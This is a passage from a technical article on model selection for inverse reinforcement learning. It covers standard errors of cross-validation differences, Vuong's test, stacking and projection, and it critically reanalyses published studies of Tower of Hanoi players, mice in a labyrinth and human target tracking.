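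When the unit is the person, the analyst adds up the differences for each commuter. If the 20 totals have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of their sum is 5 × √20 = 22.4. If the decisions were independent, the totals would have a standard deviation of about 4.0. An average correlation of only 0.03 between two decisions by the same person is enough to raise it to 5.

Neither calculation shows a clear difference between the two sets. If the average advantage stayed the same, the lead would reach two standard errors with about 6,400 independent decisions, or with nearly 500 commuters making 20 decisions each.

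### Wells in Bangladesh

Vehtari and colleagues also apply the procedure to a real non-nested comparison. Surveyors in a small area of Bangladesh asked people whose wells had elevated arsenic levels whether they were interested in getting water from a neighbour's well. Both models are logistic regressions, which have the same form as a soft-optimal model of a single choice. Both use the distance to the nearest safe well, but one adds the arsenic level and the other adds its logarithm.

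The logarithmic version leads by 16.4, which is 3.7 times the standard error of 4.4. Both versions have the same number of parameters, so the penalties in AIC and BIC cancel.

A plot of the pointwise differences against the arsenic level shows that the lead comes from 10 to 15 people with high levels who did not want to switch. The linear version predicts that switching is almost certain at very high levels, so it scores badly when someone at those levels does not want to switch. The logarithm rises more slowly. If these people accounted for the whole lead, they would contribute 1.1 to 1.6 each on average. Their records are worth checking, because a few data-entry errors could have produced a similar lead.

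### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

The same question arises in one of the founding studies of dynamic discrete choice. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Shum, in *Lecture notes*, explains the trade-off: replacing an engine has a fixed cost but lowers future maintenance costs. The reward can be written as

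r(keep) = −c(mileage)

r(replace) = −(replacement cost) − c(0)

where c is the maintenance cost. Choosing a form for c amounts to choosing a feature. For example, c could be proportional to mileage or to the square root of mileage. Neither form contains the other, although a cubic polynomial would contain the straight line.

Each of these two versions has two parameters, the replacement cost and a slope. The gap in AIC or BIC is therefore twice the gap in log-likelihood, whatever n the analyst uses. A table of maximised log-likelihoods is enough to rank the two cost functions, but computing the standard error of the gap requires the probability that each version assigns to every decision.

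Rare replacements can make that standard error large. Suppose a record contains 5,000 monthly decisions, of which 50 are replacements. If one version gives a 1.0% chance of replacement each month and the other 1.3%, their log scores differ by 0.26 when Zurcher replaces the engine but by only 0.003 when he keeps it. If the differences at replacements vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, those 50 decisions give a standard error of 2.1, and the other 4,950 barely change it. A lead of 1 in log-likelihood, or 2 AIC points, would be less than half a standard error.

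The analyst could group the decisions by bus to allow for differences between buses, but not by person, because Zurcher made all of them. The comparison can therefore show which cost function better predicts his choices, but not which better predicts the choices of other maintenance managers.

### Vuong's test and overlapping sets

In 1989, the economist Quang Vuong turned much the same calculation into a formal test. The null hypothesis is that the two models predict equally well at their ideal weights. The test statistic is

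z = (log L₁ − log L₂) / (√n × ω)

where L₁ and L₂ are the maximised likelihoods and ω is the standard deviation of the pointwise log-likelihood differences. If the hypothesis is true and the models' ideal predictions differ, z follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. The analyst can also adjust the numerator for the number of weights. If the log-likelihoods gave the same lead of 9 as above, z would be 0.5 by decision and 0.4 by person, with p-values of 0.62 and 0.69.

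The condition that the ideal predictions differ can fail. Models can be non-nested in different ways, according to one message in the exchange between Roa, Lumley and Robinson (2006). The sets {time, turns} and {time, scenery} overlap, because both contain models in which only time matters. If commuters care only about time, the two sets make the same ideal predictions and the true value of ω is zero. The fitted weights still differ slightly by chance, so z is a ratio of two chance quantities.

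If turns and scenery are uncorrelated and the model is otherwise correct, z then has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. It almost never passes the usual cut-off of 1.96, so the test detects differences far too rarely. When one set has one useless feature and the other has ten, the unadjusted z is shifted towards the larger set by 1.3 on average.

Vuong first tests whether ω is zero and uses z only if the test rejects that hypothesis. Another option is to fit the combined set {time, turns, scenery} and use nested comparisons to test whether adding scenery improves on {time, turns} and whether adding turns improves on {time, scenery}. If scenery and turns both help, there is no reason to choose between the original sets.

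### When the standard error is too small

Leave-one-out has related problems when two sets make similar predictions. Suppose scenery is irrelevant, and let z now be its fitted weight divided by that weight's standard error. Under the parabola used to derive AIC, adding scenery changes the leave-one-out score by about ½z² − 1 and the true elpd by about −½z². The paired standard error is roughly |z|.

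| z | Estimated change | True change | Error | Paired standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.98 | −0.02 | −0.96 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −2.00 | +3.00 | 2.0 |

The estimate is most favourable when scenery does the most harm, because the same chance pattern raises the score and worsens predictions of new decisions. In the first row, scenery appears harmful by almost five standard errors even though it hardly matters. The estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1.4, but the paired standard error is below 0.7 half the time.

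*Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* finds the same pattern in simulations of nested linear regressions, with 2,000 data sets per setting and 16 to 1,024 observations per data set. The standard error was usually too small when the extra feature had little or no effect, or when there were few observations. The estimated and true differences were negatively correlated when the extra feature had no effect. The errors remained skewed in this nested case even with more data.

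Skewness can be less of a problem when neither feature set contains the other. In the paper's theoretical calculations for pairs of models that each have one feature the other lacks, the extreme skewness falls as n grows, most noticeably when the two features have equal effects.

The paper argues that choosing the wrong feature set is unlikely to reduce accuracy much when the two sets make very similar predictions. This does little to help an analyst who wants to know whether commuters care about scenery at all. The posterior for the scenery weight in the larger model may be more informative.

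In the simulations, a single outlier with a mean 20 standard deviations from normal could bias the estimated difference in either direction. A more accurate standard error would not fix this bias, so the paper recommends checking and improving the model before comparing scores.

According to the paper, the standard error is less reliable with fewer than about 100 observations, even when the model is correct and the predictions differ. When each group gets one joint score, the relevant count is probably the number of groups, according to the paper. The value of 22.4 for the twenty commuters is therefore only a rough guide. In the simulations, the Bayesian bootstrap, which repeatedly gives the units random weights, had no practical advantage over the usual normal approximation.

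### Searching through many sets

The standard error describes one comparison that the analyst planned in advance. Ten features give 1,023 non-empty subsets, and picking the one with the best score favours subsets that scored well by chance. If 1,000 candidates are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the best looks about 3.2 standard errors better than average. With a standard error of 5, that is a lead of about 16 from chance alone.

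Subsets of the same features tend to have correlated errors, which reduces the effect. For example, if the errors of any two subsets have a correlation of 0.75, the expected lead falls by half, to 1.6 standard errors.

For example, suppose all ten features are irrelevant and uncorrelated. In large samples, AIC keeps each one about 16% of the time, so the subset with the lowest AIC contains at least one useless feature in 82% of samples. On average, this subset's AIC is 2.6 points lower than that of a model with no features, but its predictions of new decisions are 5.7 points worse on the −2 log-likelihood scale.

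*Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* recommends comparing each candidate with the highest-scoring one when there are only a few. When there are many, it advises against using cross-validation directly for selection.

The most direct correction is to include the search in the cross-validation. The analyst leaves out a group of commuters, runs the entire search on the rest, and scores the winner on those left out. Repeating this for ten groups measures how well the whole selection procedure predicts. An exhaustive search over 1,023 subsets would take at least 10,230 fits, one per subset for each group. Requiring a larger lead takes less computation. For 1,000 planned comparisons with a common baseline, the Bonferroni correction raises the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors to about 4.1. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%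 if the normal approximation holds that far into the tail.

### Projection onto smaller sets

Projection reduces overfitting by fitting the smaller sets to a model's predictions instead of to the recorded choices. The analyst first fits a reference model with all ten features and a sensible prior. For each smaller set, the analyst then finds the weights that minimise

sum over decisions of [sum over actions of P_ref(a|s) × log(P_ref(a|s) / P_sub(a|s))]

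where P_ref comes from the reference model and P_sub from the smaller set. This quantity is the expected loss in log score from using the smaller set if the reference model is right. If the reference gives the faster road a probability of 0.70 and the smaller set gives it 0.67, the loss is about 0.002 per decision, or 0.8 over 400 decisions.

The reference model has smoothed out much of the chance variation in the choices, so a small set is less likely to be selected because it happens to match that variation. A forward search that adds one feature at a time needs at most 55 projections for ten features. The analyst then chooses the smallest set that predicts nearly as well as the reference model.

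*Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* recommends projection for large searches. However, if the reference model is wrong about how commuters plan, projection fits every smaller set to those mistakes. The final comparison with the reference also relies on a paired standard error, which may be too small when the two make similar predictions.

### Stacking

If the goal is prediction, the analyst may not need to choose a single set. Stacking averages the candidates' predictions, using the weights w that maximise

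sum over decisions of log(sum over feature sets m of wₘ × pₘ(yᵢ | all decisions except i))

where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Suppose {time, turns} gives a leave-one-out probability of 0.8 to the chosen road in 205 decisions and 0.3 in the other 195, while {distance, scenery} does the reverse. The first set leads by 9.8, with a standard error of 19.6. Weights based only on this lead, calculated like Akaike weights, would give the first set more than 0.999. Stacking gives it 0.53. The combined score is −239, compared with −281 and −290 for the separate sets.

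According to work cited in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, stacking predicts better than weighting models by their leave-one-out differences, even when the weights account for uncertainty. Near-duplicate models also reduce the other candidates' weights under the difference-based methods.

Stacking weights are hard to interpret. In this example, a weight of 0.53 might reflect two groups of commuters with different preferences, or one group that cares about all four features. It is not the probability that commuters care about time and turns. Fitting the combined feature set and allowing the reward weights to vary between people would help distinguish the two explanations.

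### Structural risk minimisation

Two selection methods designed for IRL take a different approach. Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, replace the log-likelihood with a test of whether the recorded policy is optimal for a candidate reward. If it is, a small change to the policy cannot increase its expected total reward, so the gradient of that total with respect to the policy's parameters is zero. Their method has four steps:

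1. Fit a policy of a known form to the M recorded trajectories.
2. For each feature set, find the reward weights that bring the estimated gradients closest to zero on average.
3. Add a penalty based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random plus and minus signs.
4. Choose the feature set with the lowest total.

For a linear reward, the penalty grows with the sum of each feature's largest size in the record and shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so the method favours simple sets when the record is small. Qu and colleagues suggest nested candidate sets, but the method also accepts non-nested ones.

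The test used a simulated control task with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. The five nested candidate feature sets ranged from linear to cubic terms in the state and action, and the third matched the true reward. With 1,000 trajectories, the third also had the lowest average total over 50 experiments, although one of the two simpler sets was occasionally selected in individual runs.

The accompanying guarantee bounds the expected size of the gradient for the chosen reward. One term in the bound depends on the number of candidates, C, and grows with the square root of log(4(C + 1)/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. With δ = 0.05, going from 5 candidates to 1,023 increases this term by only 35%. The guarantee does not cover how well the reward predicts individual choices.

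Several assumptions would make the method hard to apply to the commuters. A soft-optimal policy trades some reward for randomness, so the gradient of the reward alone need not be zero even at the true weights. The linear version also requires non-negative weights that sum to one, so the analyst must know in advance whether each feature is attractive or unattractive. Like a quadratic penalty, the method depends on the features' units, so they need a common scale.

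### Selecting polynomial features

In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) start with a large set of candidate features, consisting of all the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products, and rank them individually. Four state variables, for example, give 14 candidates. Because maximum-entropy IRL matches expected feature totals to the record, a reward with all the candidates matches the means and covariances of the state variables.

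To choose among the candidates, the method estimates each state's probability from how often it appears in the record, then multiplies these probabilities along each trajectory. Under the maximum-entropy model, the log probability of a trajectory should be linear in its feature totals. The method therefore computes an F-statistic for each feature, which compares the variation a straight line explains with the variation it doesn't, and keeps the features with the highest values.

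Baimukashev and colleagues tested the method on three simulated control tasks, using trained reinforcement-learning agents as the experts. The table gives the average true reward over ten test runs, where higher is better.

| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.8 | 8.4 | −500.0 |
| All candidates | −220.8 | 114.7 | −132.3 |
| Chosen by hand | −214.1 | 92.9 | −500.0 |
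| Chosen by the method | −216.8 | 454.9 | −134.6 |
| Benchmark agent trained on the true reward | −157.0 | 500.0 | −73.5 |

Selection made a large difference only in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In the other two tasks, using every candidate worked about as well. These scores measure how well a new agent performs a task whose true reward is known, so they do not show how well the method would predict commuters' choices.

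The ranking requires only one test per feature, but it can miss features that matter only in combination and keep several that carry the same information. Multiplying state probabilities also ignores the layout of the road network, so a bridge that every commuter has to cross would look popular even if they all disliked it. Qu and colleagues also criticise the method for ignoring model complexity and using features of states but not actions.

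An analyst could still use such a ranking to shorten a search. Adding ten features one at a time in order of rank gives ten nested sets instead of 1,023 subsets, and the analyst can use cross-validation to choose where to stop. The analyst must redo the ranking in each fold without the held-out commuters, or their choices will influence the order of the features.

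## Where the criteria disagree on recorded behaviour

Three published studies give enough detail to check how much the choice of criterion matters in practice, which the commuters' invented scores cannot show. The studies cover people solving a puzzle, mice in a maze and people following a moving target. In the puzzle study, AIC and BIC select different feature sets from the same fits.

### Rewards for the Tower of Hanoi

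Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava (2024), in *Fostering human learning in sequential decision-making*, studied how people learn the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with computer feedback. A player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks there are 81 arrangements, which serve as the states, and each allows two or three moves. Every puzzle started with all the disks on the first peg and had a random target. The player could use up to 1.5 times the minimum number of moves, rounded up.

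The model comparison uses 200 training trajectories from people who saw a score of +2 after a move towards the target and −2 after a move away from it. Gupta and colleagues sorted the trajectories into six groups by the target's region, cut each trajectory where it first entered that region, and fitted each group separately.

They tried two nested feature sets. The larger has an indicator for each of the 81 states, so every state can have its own reward. The smaller allows a nonzero reward in only 8 states, chosen from the corners where one region of the puzzle connects to another. They combined each feature set with several assumptions about the feedback, written H here, with κ as its weight.

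| How feedback enters | Values that determine the choice | Parameters with 81 states | Parameters with 8 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Q | 81 | 8 |
| Added to the value | Q + κH | 82 | 9 |
| Added to the reward | Q recomputed from r + κH | 82 | 9 |
| Feedback alone | κH | 1 | 1 |

Adding feedback to the reward barely improved on ignoring it. The scores per trajectory with feedback added to the value are below (lower is better).

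| Group | Trajectories | AIC, 81 states | AIC, 8 states | BIC, 81 states | BIC, 8 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 23.02 | 22.54 | 26.45 | 22.92 |
| 2 | 34 | 22.70 | 24.03 | 26.38 | 24.43 |
| 3 | 27 | 26.94 | 27.74 | 30.87 | 28.17 |
| 4 | 31 | 20.68 | 21.26 | 24.47 | 21.68 |
| 5 | 32 | 23.49 | 23.62 | 27.25 | 24.03 |
| 6 | 35 | 26.56 | 27.25 | 30.21 | 27.65 |

AIC is lower for 81 states than for 8 in five of the six groups, while BIC is lower for 8 states in all six. Multiplying the criteria by the number of trajectories and removing the penalties gives the improvement in −2 log L from the 73 extra weights, which is between 126 and 191 points depending on the group. The AIC penalty for these weights is 146 points, and the BIC penalty is between 241 and 271. The improvement is larger than the AIC penalty but smaller than the BIC penalty in every group except group 1, where it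 is smaller than both.

When the model ignores feedback, the criteria agree.

| Group | AIC, 81 states | AIC, 8 states | BIC, 81 states | BIC, 8 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.65 | 31.84 | 27.03 | 32.18 |
| 2 | 27.76 | 41.72 | 31.40 | 42.08 |
| 3 | 30.84 | 44.04 | 34.73 | 44.43 |
| 4 | 21.65 | 30.49 | 25.40 | 30.86 |
| 5 | 27.69 | 42.78 | 31.40 | 43.15 |
| 6 | 30.42 | 43.53 | 34.02 | 43.89 |

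In the model without feedback, the extra weights improve the fit by 420 to 629 points, far more than either penalty, because only the state rewards can explain why people made good moves. Once feedback is included, it explains much of this behaviour, and most of the state rewards add little. The evidence for a feature set therefore depends heavily on what else the behaviour model contains.

### Trajectories or moves as the sample size

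Gupta and colleagues define n as the number of observations. The published scores show which unit they counted, because AIC and BIC share the same log-likelihood and differ only in their penalties:

BIC − AIC = k × (log n − 2)

For group 4, with 81 weights and n = 31, this gives 116 points, or 3.75 per trajectory, which matches the published gap of 25.40 − 21.65 = 3.75. If n counted moves, at ten per trajectory, it would be 310 and the gap would be 9.76, so n must be the number of trajectories. The other groups lead to the same conclusion.

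By that count, the larger feature set has 81 weights for between 27 and 41 observations, too few for AICc to be meaningful. AIC's large-sample justification is also hard to defend with so few observations.

Everyone in a group shares one set of weights, so n should be the number of moves, by the same reasoning as for the commuters. Ten moves per trajectory is a reasonable assumption for a recalculation, because the shortest route into the target region takes 8 moves in two of the groups and 12 in the other four.

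| Group 4, feedback ignored | 81 states | 8 states |
|---|---|---|
| AIC per trajectory | 21.65 | 30.49 |
| BIC per trajectory, n = 31 | 25.40 | 30.86 |
| BIC per trajectory, n = 310 | 31.41 | 31.45 |

The 81-state reward's total lead falls from about 169 points to about 1. BIC would select the 8-state reward if trajectories averaged more than 10.2 moves. The ranking for group 1 would reverse at about 18 moves, and the rankings for the remaining groups could not reverse because no puzzle allowed more than 23 moves.

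The scores also suggest a problem with the 8-state fits that ignore feedback. Without the penalty, their average log-likelihood per trajectory ranges from −15.0 in group 4 to −21.7 in group 3. Choosing at random among at most three legal moves lowers the log-likelihood by at most log 3, or 1.10, per move. An average of −15.0 is therefore equivalent to about 14 random moves, and the averages in groups 2, 3, 5 and 6 are equivalent to 19 or 20.

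People given this feedback solved 91.5% of their training puzzles within the limit, so they are unlikely to have needed 19 or 20 moves on average just to reach the target region. More likely, these fits predict worse than random choice. A converged fit should not do so, because setting every weight to zero gives nearly random choices. AIC and BIC may therefore agree in this model because the fit of the smaller feature set failed, and the recalculation for group 4 would have the same problem.

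### Counting weights after the L1 penalty

Gupta and colleagues fitted every model with an L1 penalty and chose its strength by five-fold cross-validation, but they counted all 81 or 82 parameters when computing AIC and BIC. As explained earlier, the number of nonzero weights is the better count after such a fit, although the exact result is for linear regression.

A lower parameter count would help the larger feature set. With feedback added to the value and n equal to the number of trajectories, BIC would select the 81-state reward if the number of parameters it used in addition to those of the 8-state reward were below the following number.

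| Group | Extra parameters counted | BIC favours 81 states below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 34 |
| 2 | 73 | 54 |
| 3 | 73 | 51 |
| 4 | 73 | 48 |
| 5 | 73 | 43 |
| 6 | 73 | 48 |

If the penalty left 40 extra nonzero weights in each group, AIC would select the 81-state reward in all six groups, and BIC would select it in all but group 1. If the sample size counted each of the ten moves in a trajectory, the most extra weights at which BIC would still select the 81-state reward would fall to between 21 and 33, depending on the group.

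Many of the 81 weights may also have been unidentifiable. Each visited state has at most three moves, so its move probabilities can determine at most two independent combinations of weights. If everyone in a group followed the same eight-move route, the record could determine at most 15 such combinations. Real players wandered, which raises the number, but their trajectories stop at the target region, and the states in the opposite part of the puzzle mattered mainly to players who got lost.

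Correcting n raises the penalty on the larger set and correcting the parameter count lowers it, so the published BIC values do not settle the choice between 81 and 8 states. Cross-validation could help with this choice and requires neither number. Gupta and colleagues could compare feature sets using the held-out log-likelihoods from the folds they already used to choose the penalty strength. They would need an outer set of folds to remove the small advantage from tuning the penalty on the same data. If each fold held out whole participants, the comparison would also test predictions for new people.

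### Did people use their own rewards at all?

Gupta and colleagues mainly wanted to know how people use feedback, and they conclude that people treat it as a sign of long-term success and add it to their own sense of a move's value. In the main rival model, people follow the feedback alone. The table below gives the comparison with the 8-state reward, and its last two columns show the combined model's total BIC lead.

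| Group | AIC, Q + κH | AIC, κH | BIC, Q + κH | BIC, κH | Lead, n = trajectories | Lead, ten moves each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.54 | 22.92 | 22.92 | 22.96 | 2 | −17 |
| 2 | 24.03 | 24.76 | 24.43 | 24.80 | 13 | −6 |
| 3 | 27.74 | 28.43 | 28.17 | 28.48 | 8 | −10 |
| 4 | 21.26 | 22.20 | 21.68 | 22.25 | 18 | −1 |
| 5 | 23.62 | 24.41 | 24.03 | 24.45 | 13 | −5 |
| 6 | 27.25 | 27.57 | 27.65 | 27.62 | −1 | −19 |

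The paper says that the combined model is consistently best by both criteria, but in group 6 BIC is lower for feedback alone, 27.62 against 27.65. That gap is too small to mean much. The feedback-alone model contains no state rewards, so its score should be the same whether the analysis allows 81 states or 8. But its AIC differs between the two published tables by 0.03 to 0.11, perhaps because cross-validation chose a different penalty strength. If we use its group 6 BIC from the 81-state table, 27.66, the combined model has the lower BIC by 0.01.

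The choice of n matters far more. The combined model has eight more parameters, so counting ten moves per trajectory instead of one observation adds 8 × log 10, or 18.4 points, to its relative penalty in each group. The feedback-only model then has the lower BIC in all six groups. This result does not depend much on the assumed ten moves. Five of the groups reverse at any average above 5.4 moves per trajectory, and even a perfect player needs 8. Group 4 reverses at about 9.

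AIC still supports the combined model in every group, by 11 to 29 points. If differences between participants made the variance of the score twice the curvature, Takeuchi's correction would remove that lead in groups 1 and 6 but not in the other four. This is fair evidence that the state rewards improve predictions, but BIC's support for them depends on counting trajectories and counting every penalised weight.

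All these models also assume rewards stayed the same across the ten training puzzles. In another part of the study, Gupta and colleagues inferred rewards from only the last five puzzles, because people might still have been learning in the first five. The 200 trajectories compared here cover all ten puzzles. Someone who learned to value the right states halfway through would look like a person with weak state rewards, which would favour the feedback-alone model.

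### How many rewards does a mouse have?

A thirsty mouse heads for water and later for home. A single reward function has to average over these two goals, so some IRL methods let the reward switch during a trajectory. Switching in effect adds a hidden feature, the animal's current intention, and the analyst has to decide how many values it can take.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) introduced such a method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*. It assumes K reward functions and a fixed probability, at every step, for each possible switch from one to another. The algorithm alternates between estimating which reward function was active at each decision and refitting the reward functions.

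Zhu and colleagues applied the method to recordings of mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. Ten mice had restricted access to water outside the maze and another ten did not. After preprocessing, there were 200 trajectories from the restricted mice and 207 from the others. The researchers held out 20% of each set for testing and fitted between one and four rewards.

For the water-restricted mice, the held-out log-likelihood rose significantly with the number of rewards, but BIC was lowest at two. Zhu and colleagues chose two rewards and called them "thirsty", which leads to the water port, and "tired", which leads back to the entrance. BIC was also lowest at two for the unrestricted mice, and the researchers called those rewards "exploring" and "tired".

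In the restricted group, the two criteria scored the same family of models on the same mice, so their disagreement comes from the criteria themselves. How much weight to give BIC depends on the parameter count it uses. HIQL lets each reward take any value for each of 4 actions in each of 127 states, so each reward has 508 numbers. As with the free reward table for the 5-by-5 grid, at most three numbers per state are identifiable, which makes at most 381 per reward here. Adding the initial and switching probabilities gives the following counts.

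| Rewards | All numbers in the model | Identifiable, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 508 | 381 |
| 2 | 1,019 | 765 |
| 3 | 1,532 | 1,151 |
| 4 | 2,047 | 1,539 |

A third reward adds 513 parameters, of which at most 386 are identifiable, and fewer if there are states that no mouse visited. If n is the 160 training trajectories, BIC favours the third reward only if it improves the log-likelihood by about 980 when 386 parameters are counted, or 1,300 when all 513 are. If each trajectory held 100 decisions and n were the 16,000 decisions instead, these thresholds would rise to about 1,870 and 2,480. The choice of two rewards is convincing only if all four calculations support it.

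BIC's derivation also applies less well here than for a linear reward. If two rewards are enough, a third can duplicate one of them or go almost unused without changing any prediction. The model is then singular, like the neural rewards, so BIC usually penalises a surplus reward too heavily and may stop adding rewards too early.

Part of the rise in the held-out score may come from how Zhu and colleagues selected their runs. They ran the algorithm from ten random starting points and kept the run with the highest log-likelihood on the test set. If the ten scores are independent and normally distributed, the best of them averages about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. With one reward, the method solves for the answer directly, so the starting point should matter little. Models with several rewards can stop at different local optima, so they gain more from this selection. Choosing the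 run by its training score, or on a separate validation set, would remove the advantage.

The same paper applies HIQL to nine mice in a different task, where one of two spouts gave water and the correct spout changed from time to time. The researchers also had to choose the state features for this task by deciding how many past choices and outcomes to include. Each past trial has four possible combinations of choice and outcome, so a history of three trials gives 64 states and a history of five gives 1,024. The held-out log-likelihood was highest with a three-trial history. With 64 sessions of roughly 87 trials each, a five-trial history would leave about five decisions per state, so it is not surprising that longer histories predicted worse.

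Two and three rewards were both acceptable by BIC in that task, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically. The third reward describes a brief tendency to switch sides whether or not the last choice was rewarded. This may be a real strategy, but BIC does not provide evidence for preferring three rewards to two.

### Three rewards in the same labyrinth

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, returned to the water-restricted mice with a new method, PRISM. It replaces HIQL's fixed switching probabilities with a recurrent neural network that carries a summary of the trajectory from step to step, so a mouse's chance of heading home can depend on how long it has been exploring or how much it has drunk.

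They chose three rewards, for water, home and exploration, because the labyrinth has two obvious goals and the held-out log-likelihood appeared to level off from four rewards onwards. They also wanted to compare their results with SWIRL, a 2025 method whose main results, by their account, use three rewards. But the held-out scores, which appear to be averages per decision, do not show a clear plateau.

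| Rewards | Held-out log-likelihood | Gain from the last reward added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | – |
| 2 | −0.760 | 0.110 |
| 3 | −0.646 | 0.114 |
| 4 | −0.587 | 0.059 |
| 5 | −0.546 | 0.041 |
| 6 | −0.521 | 0.024 |

The record has 238 segments of 500 steps, or 119,000 decisions. Going from three rewards to four raises the total held-out log-likelihood by about 7,000, and going from five to six still adds about 2,900. Choosing the number of rewards by held-out log-likelihood would therefore give at least six. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the score keeps rising but choose three, partly because they argue that extra rewards split behaviour into segments nobody can name.

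The score may keep rising for a simpler reason. At each step, the network assigns probabilities to the rewards, and the model uses them to average the rewards' predictions of the mouse's action. As described, however, the network's input at that step includes the action itself. For example, a mouse might turn left or right at random, while one reward gives left a probability of 0.9 and another gives right 0.9. A network that receives the turn as input can always select the matching reward and score log 0.9 = −0.11, but a forecast made without that input could not average better than log 0.5 = −0.69. The probabilities used to score left and right would sum to 1.8 instead of 1.

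More rewards make it easier to match each action in this way, and testing on new trajectories does not help because the network sees the action there too. The penalties on rapid switching that PRISM uses for the labyrinth reduce this effect but do not remove it. If the held-out scores were computed with this input, they are not log predictive probabilities, and PRISM's lead over SWIRL (−0.65 against −0.73) does not come from a fair comparison. Giving the network only the current state and earlier actions would fix this.

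Zhu and colleagues chose two rewards using BIC, while Sheng and colleagues chose three using held-out prediction. Applying BIC to PRISM's training scores shows that the difference in criteria does not fully explain the different numbers of rewards. Each additional reward adds up to 381 identifiable parameters, plus 129 in the network's output layer. With n = 119,000, the BIC penalty for these parameters is about 5,960 points.

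| Change in number of rewards | Improvement in −2 log L on the training data | BIC penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 27,800 | 5,960 |
| 3 to 4 | 13,400 | 5,960 |
| 4 to 5 | 10,500 | 5,960 |
| 5 to 6 | 5,960 | 5,960 |

BIC would select five or six rewards. This calculation scales up average scores from the training folds and has the same problem with the network's input, so it is not reliable evidence about mice. But it shows that using BIC for PRISM would not bring the number of selected rewards back to two.

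The studies also prepared the data differently. Zhu and colleagues used trajectories that earlier researchers had aligned with a clustering algorithm, while Sheng and colleagues cut the raw recordings into segments of equal length. A segment of 500 steps may contain several trips to the water and back, with more opportunities to switch. Neighbouring segments may come from the same mouse, only a few minutes apart, so the test segments are not fully independent of the training segments. Leaving out whole mice would better test whether the animals share three intentions.

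Ashwood and colleagues analysed the same recordings in 2022 with dynamic IRL, in which the reward is a weighted sum of several maps and the weights drift smoothly over time. Sheng and colleagues say that dynamic IRL and SWIRL both found the same three modes as PRISM. But a map in a drifting sum differs from a reward that switches on and off, so comparing how many each method finds doesn't establish whether the methods agree about the animals.

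Zhu and colleagues varied the number of maps in dynamic IRL from one to four and found only minor improvements for the water-restricted mice. HIQL had the lower BIC whenever there was more than one reward. They take this as evidence that mice switch abruptly between goals. However, HIQL also plans with the ordinary optimal value of the next state, whereas dynamic IRL uses the soft value. In a simulated grid world, HIQL predicted better even with one reward, when neither method can switch. A cleaner comparison would use the same planner for both kinds of switching.

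### Effort and belief in target tracking

In the third study, the criteria mostly agree, and the main concern is whether the models describe the noise correctly. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) reanalysed experiments in which people followed a randomly moving target. The goal was to infer how precisely people see the target, but a slow response may also mean that moving takes effort or that the person expects the target to move differently from how it does.

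In their control models, a person tries to minimise a total cost of roughly the form

sum over time steps of [(target position − cursor position)² + c × (size of the movement)²]

The reward is the negative of this cost, so c is the weight on an effort feature. The dynamics are linear and all the noise is normally distributed, so the planning problem has an exact solution. Straub and Rothkopf compared four models, each a special case of the next.

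| Model | What it adds | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | Uncertainty about the target's position | 1 |
| Optimal actor | Uncertainty about the cursor and variability in movement | 3 |
| Bounded actor | A cost of effort, c | 4 |
| Subjective actor | The person's own beliefs about how the target moves | 6 |

The counts are for a single viewing condition. Only the step from the optimal to the bounded actor adds a reward feature. The subjective actor keeps the same features but changes the planner, because the person may now plan as if the target's position and velocity vary more or less than they really do.

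In the first data set, three people used a mouse to follow a blurred blob shown at six widths. Straub and Rothkopf sampled from each model's posterior and computed WAIC, treating each trial as one observation. The subjective actor had an Akaike weight above 0.98 for all three people, and the Kalman filter's weight was zero to machine precision.

A weight of 0.98 needs a smaller lead than it suggests. If there is only one serious rival, a difference of 7.8 points on the −2 scale is enough. Straub and Rothkopf attribute the strength of the evidence to the large amount of data that continuous tracking provides, and as with the commuters, such weights approach 0 or 1 as a record grows. Their plots of the WAIC differences with standard errors are more informative than the weights. (The printed formula adds the variance penalty that WAIC should subtract. This is presumably a misprint, since the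 scores came from ArviZ.)

The comparison also omits a model with subjective beliefs but no effort cost. Straub and Rothkopf point out that the subjective actor could represent this case with c near zero, so the posterior for c gives some evidence about whether effort is still needed once beliefs can differ from reality. Scoring the omitted model would test directly how much the effort feature adds to prediction.

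Simulations give some support for choosing models by predictive score. Straub and Rothkopf generated 20 data sets with different effort costs and movement variability from the bounded actor and from the subjective actor, then fitted all four models. The model that generated the data always had the best predictive score. Models without an effort cost overestimated uncertainty about the target's position, because in those models only poor vision could account for slow or variable responses. These tests cover only cases in which one of the candidates is exactly right, including its assumptions about noise.

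### Independent noise sixty times a second

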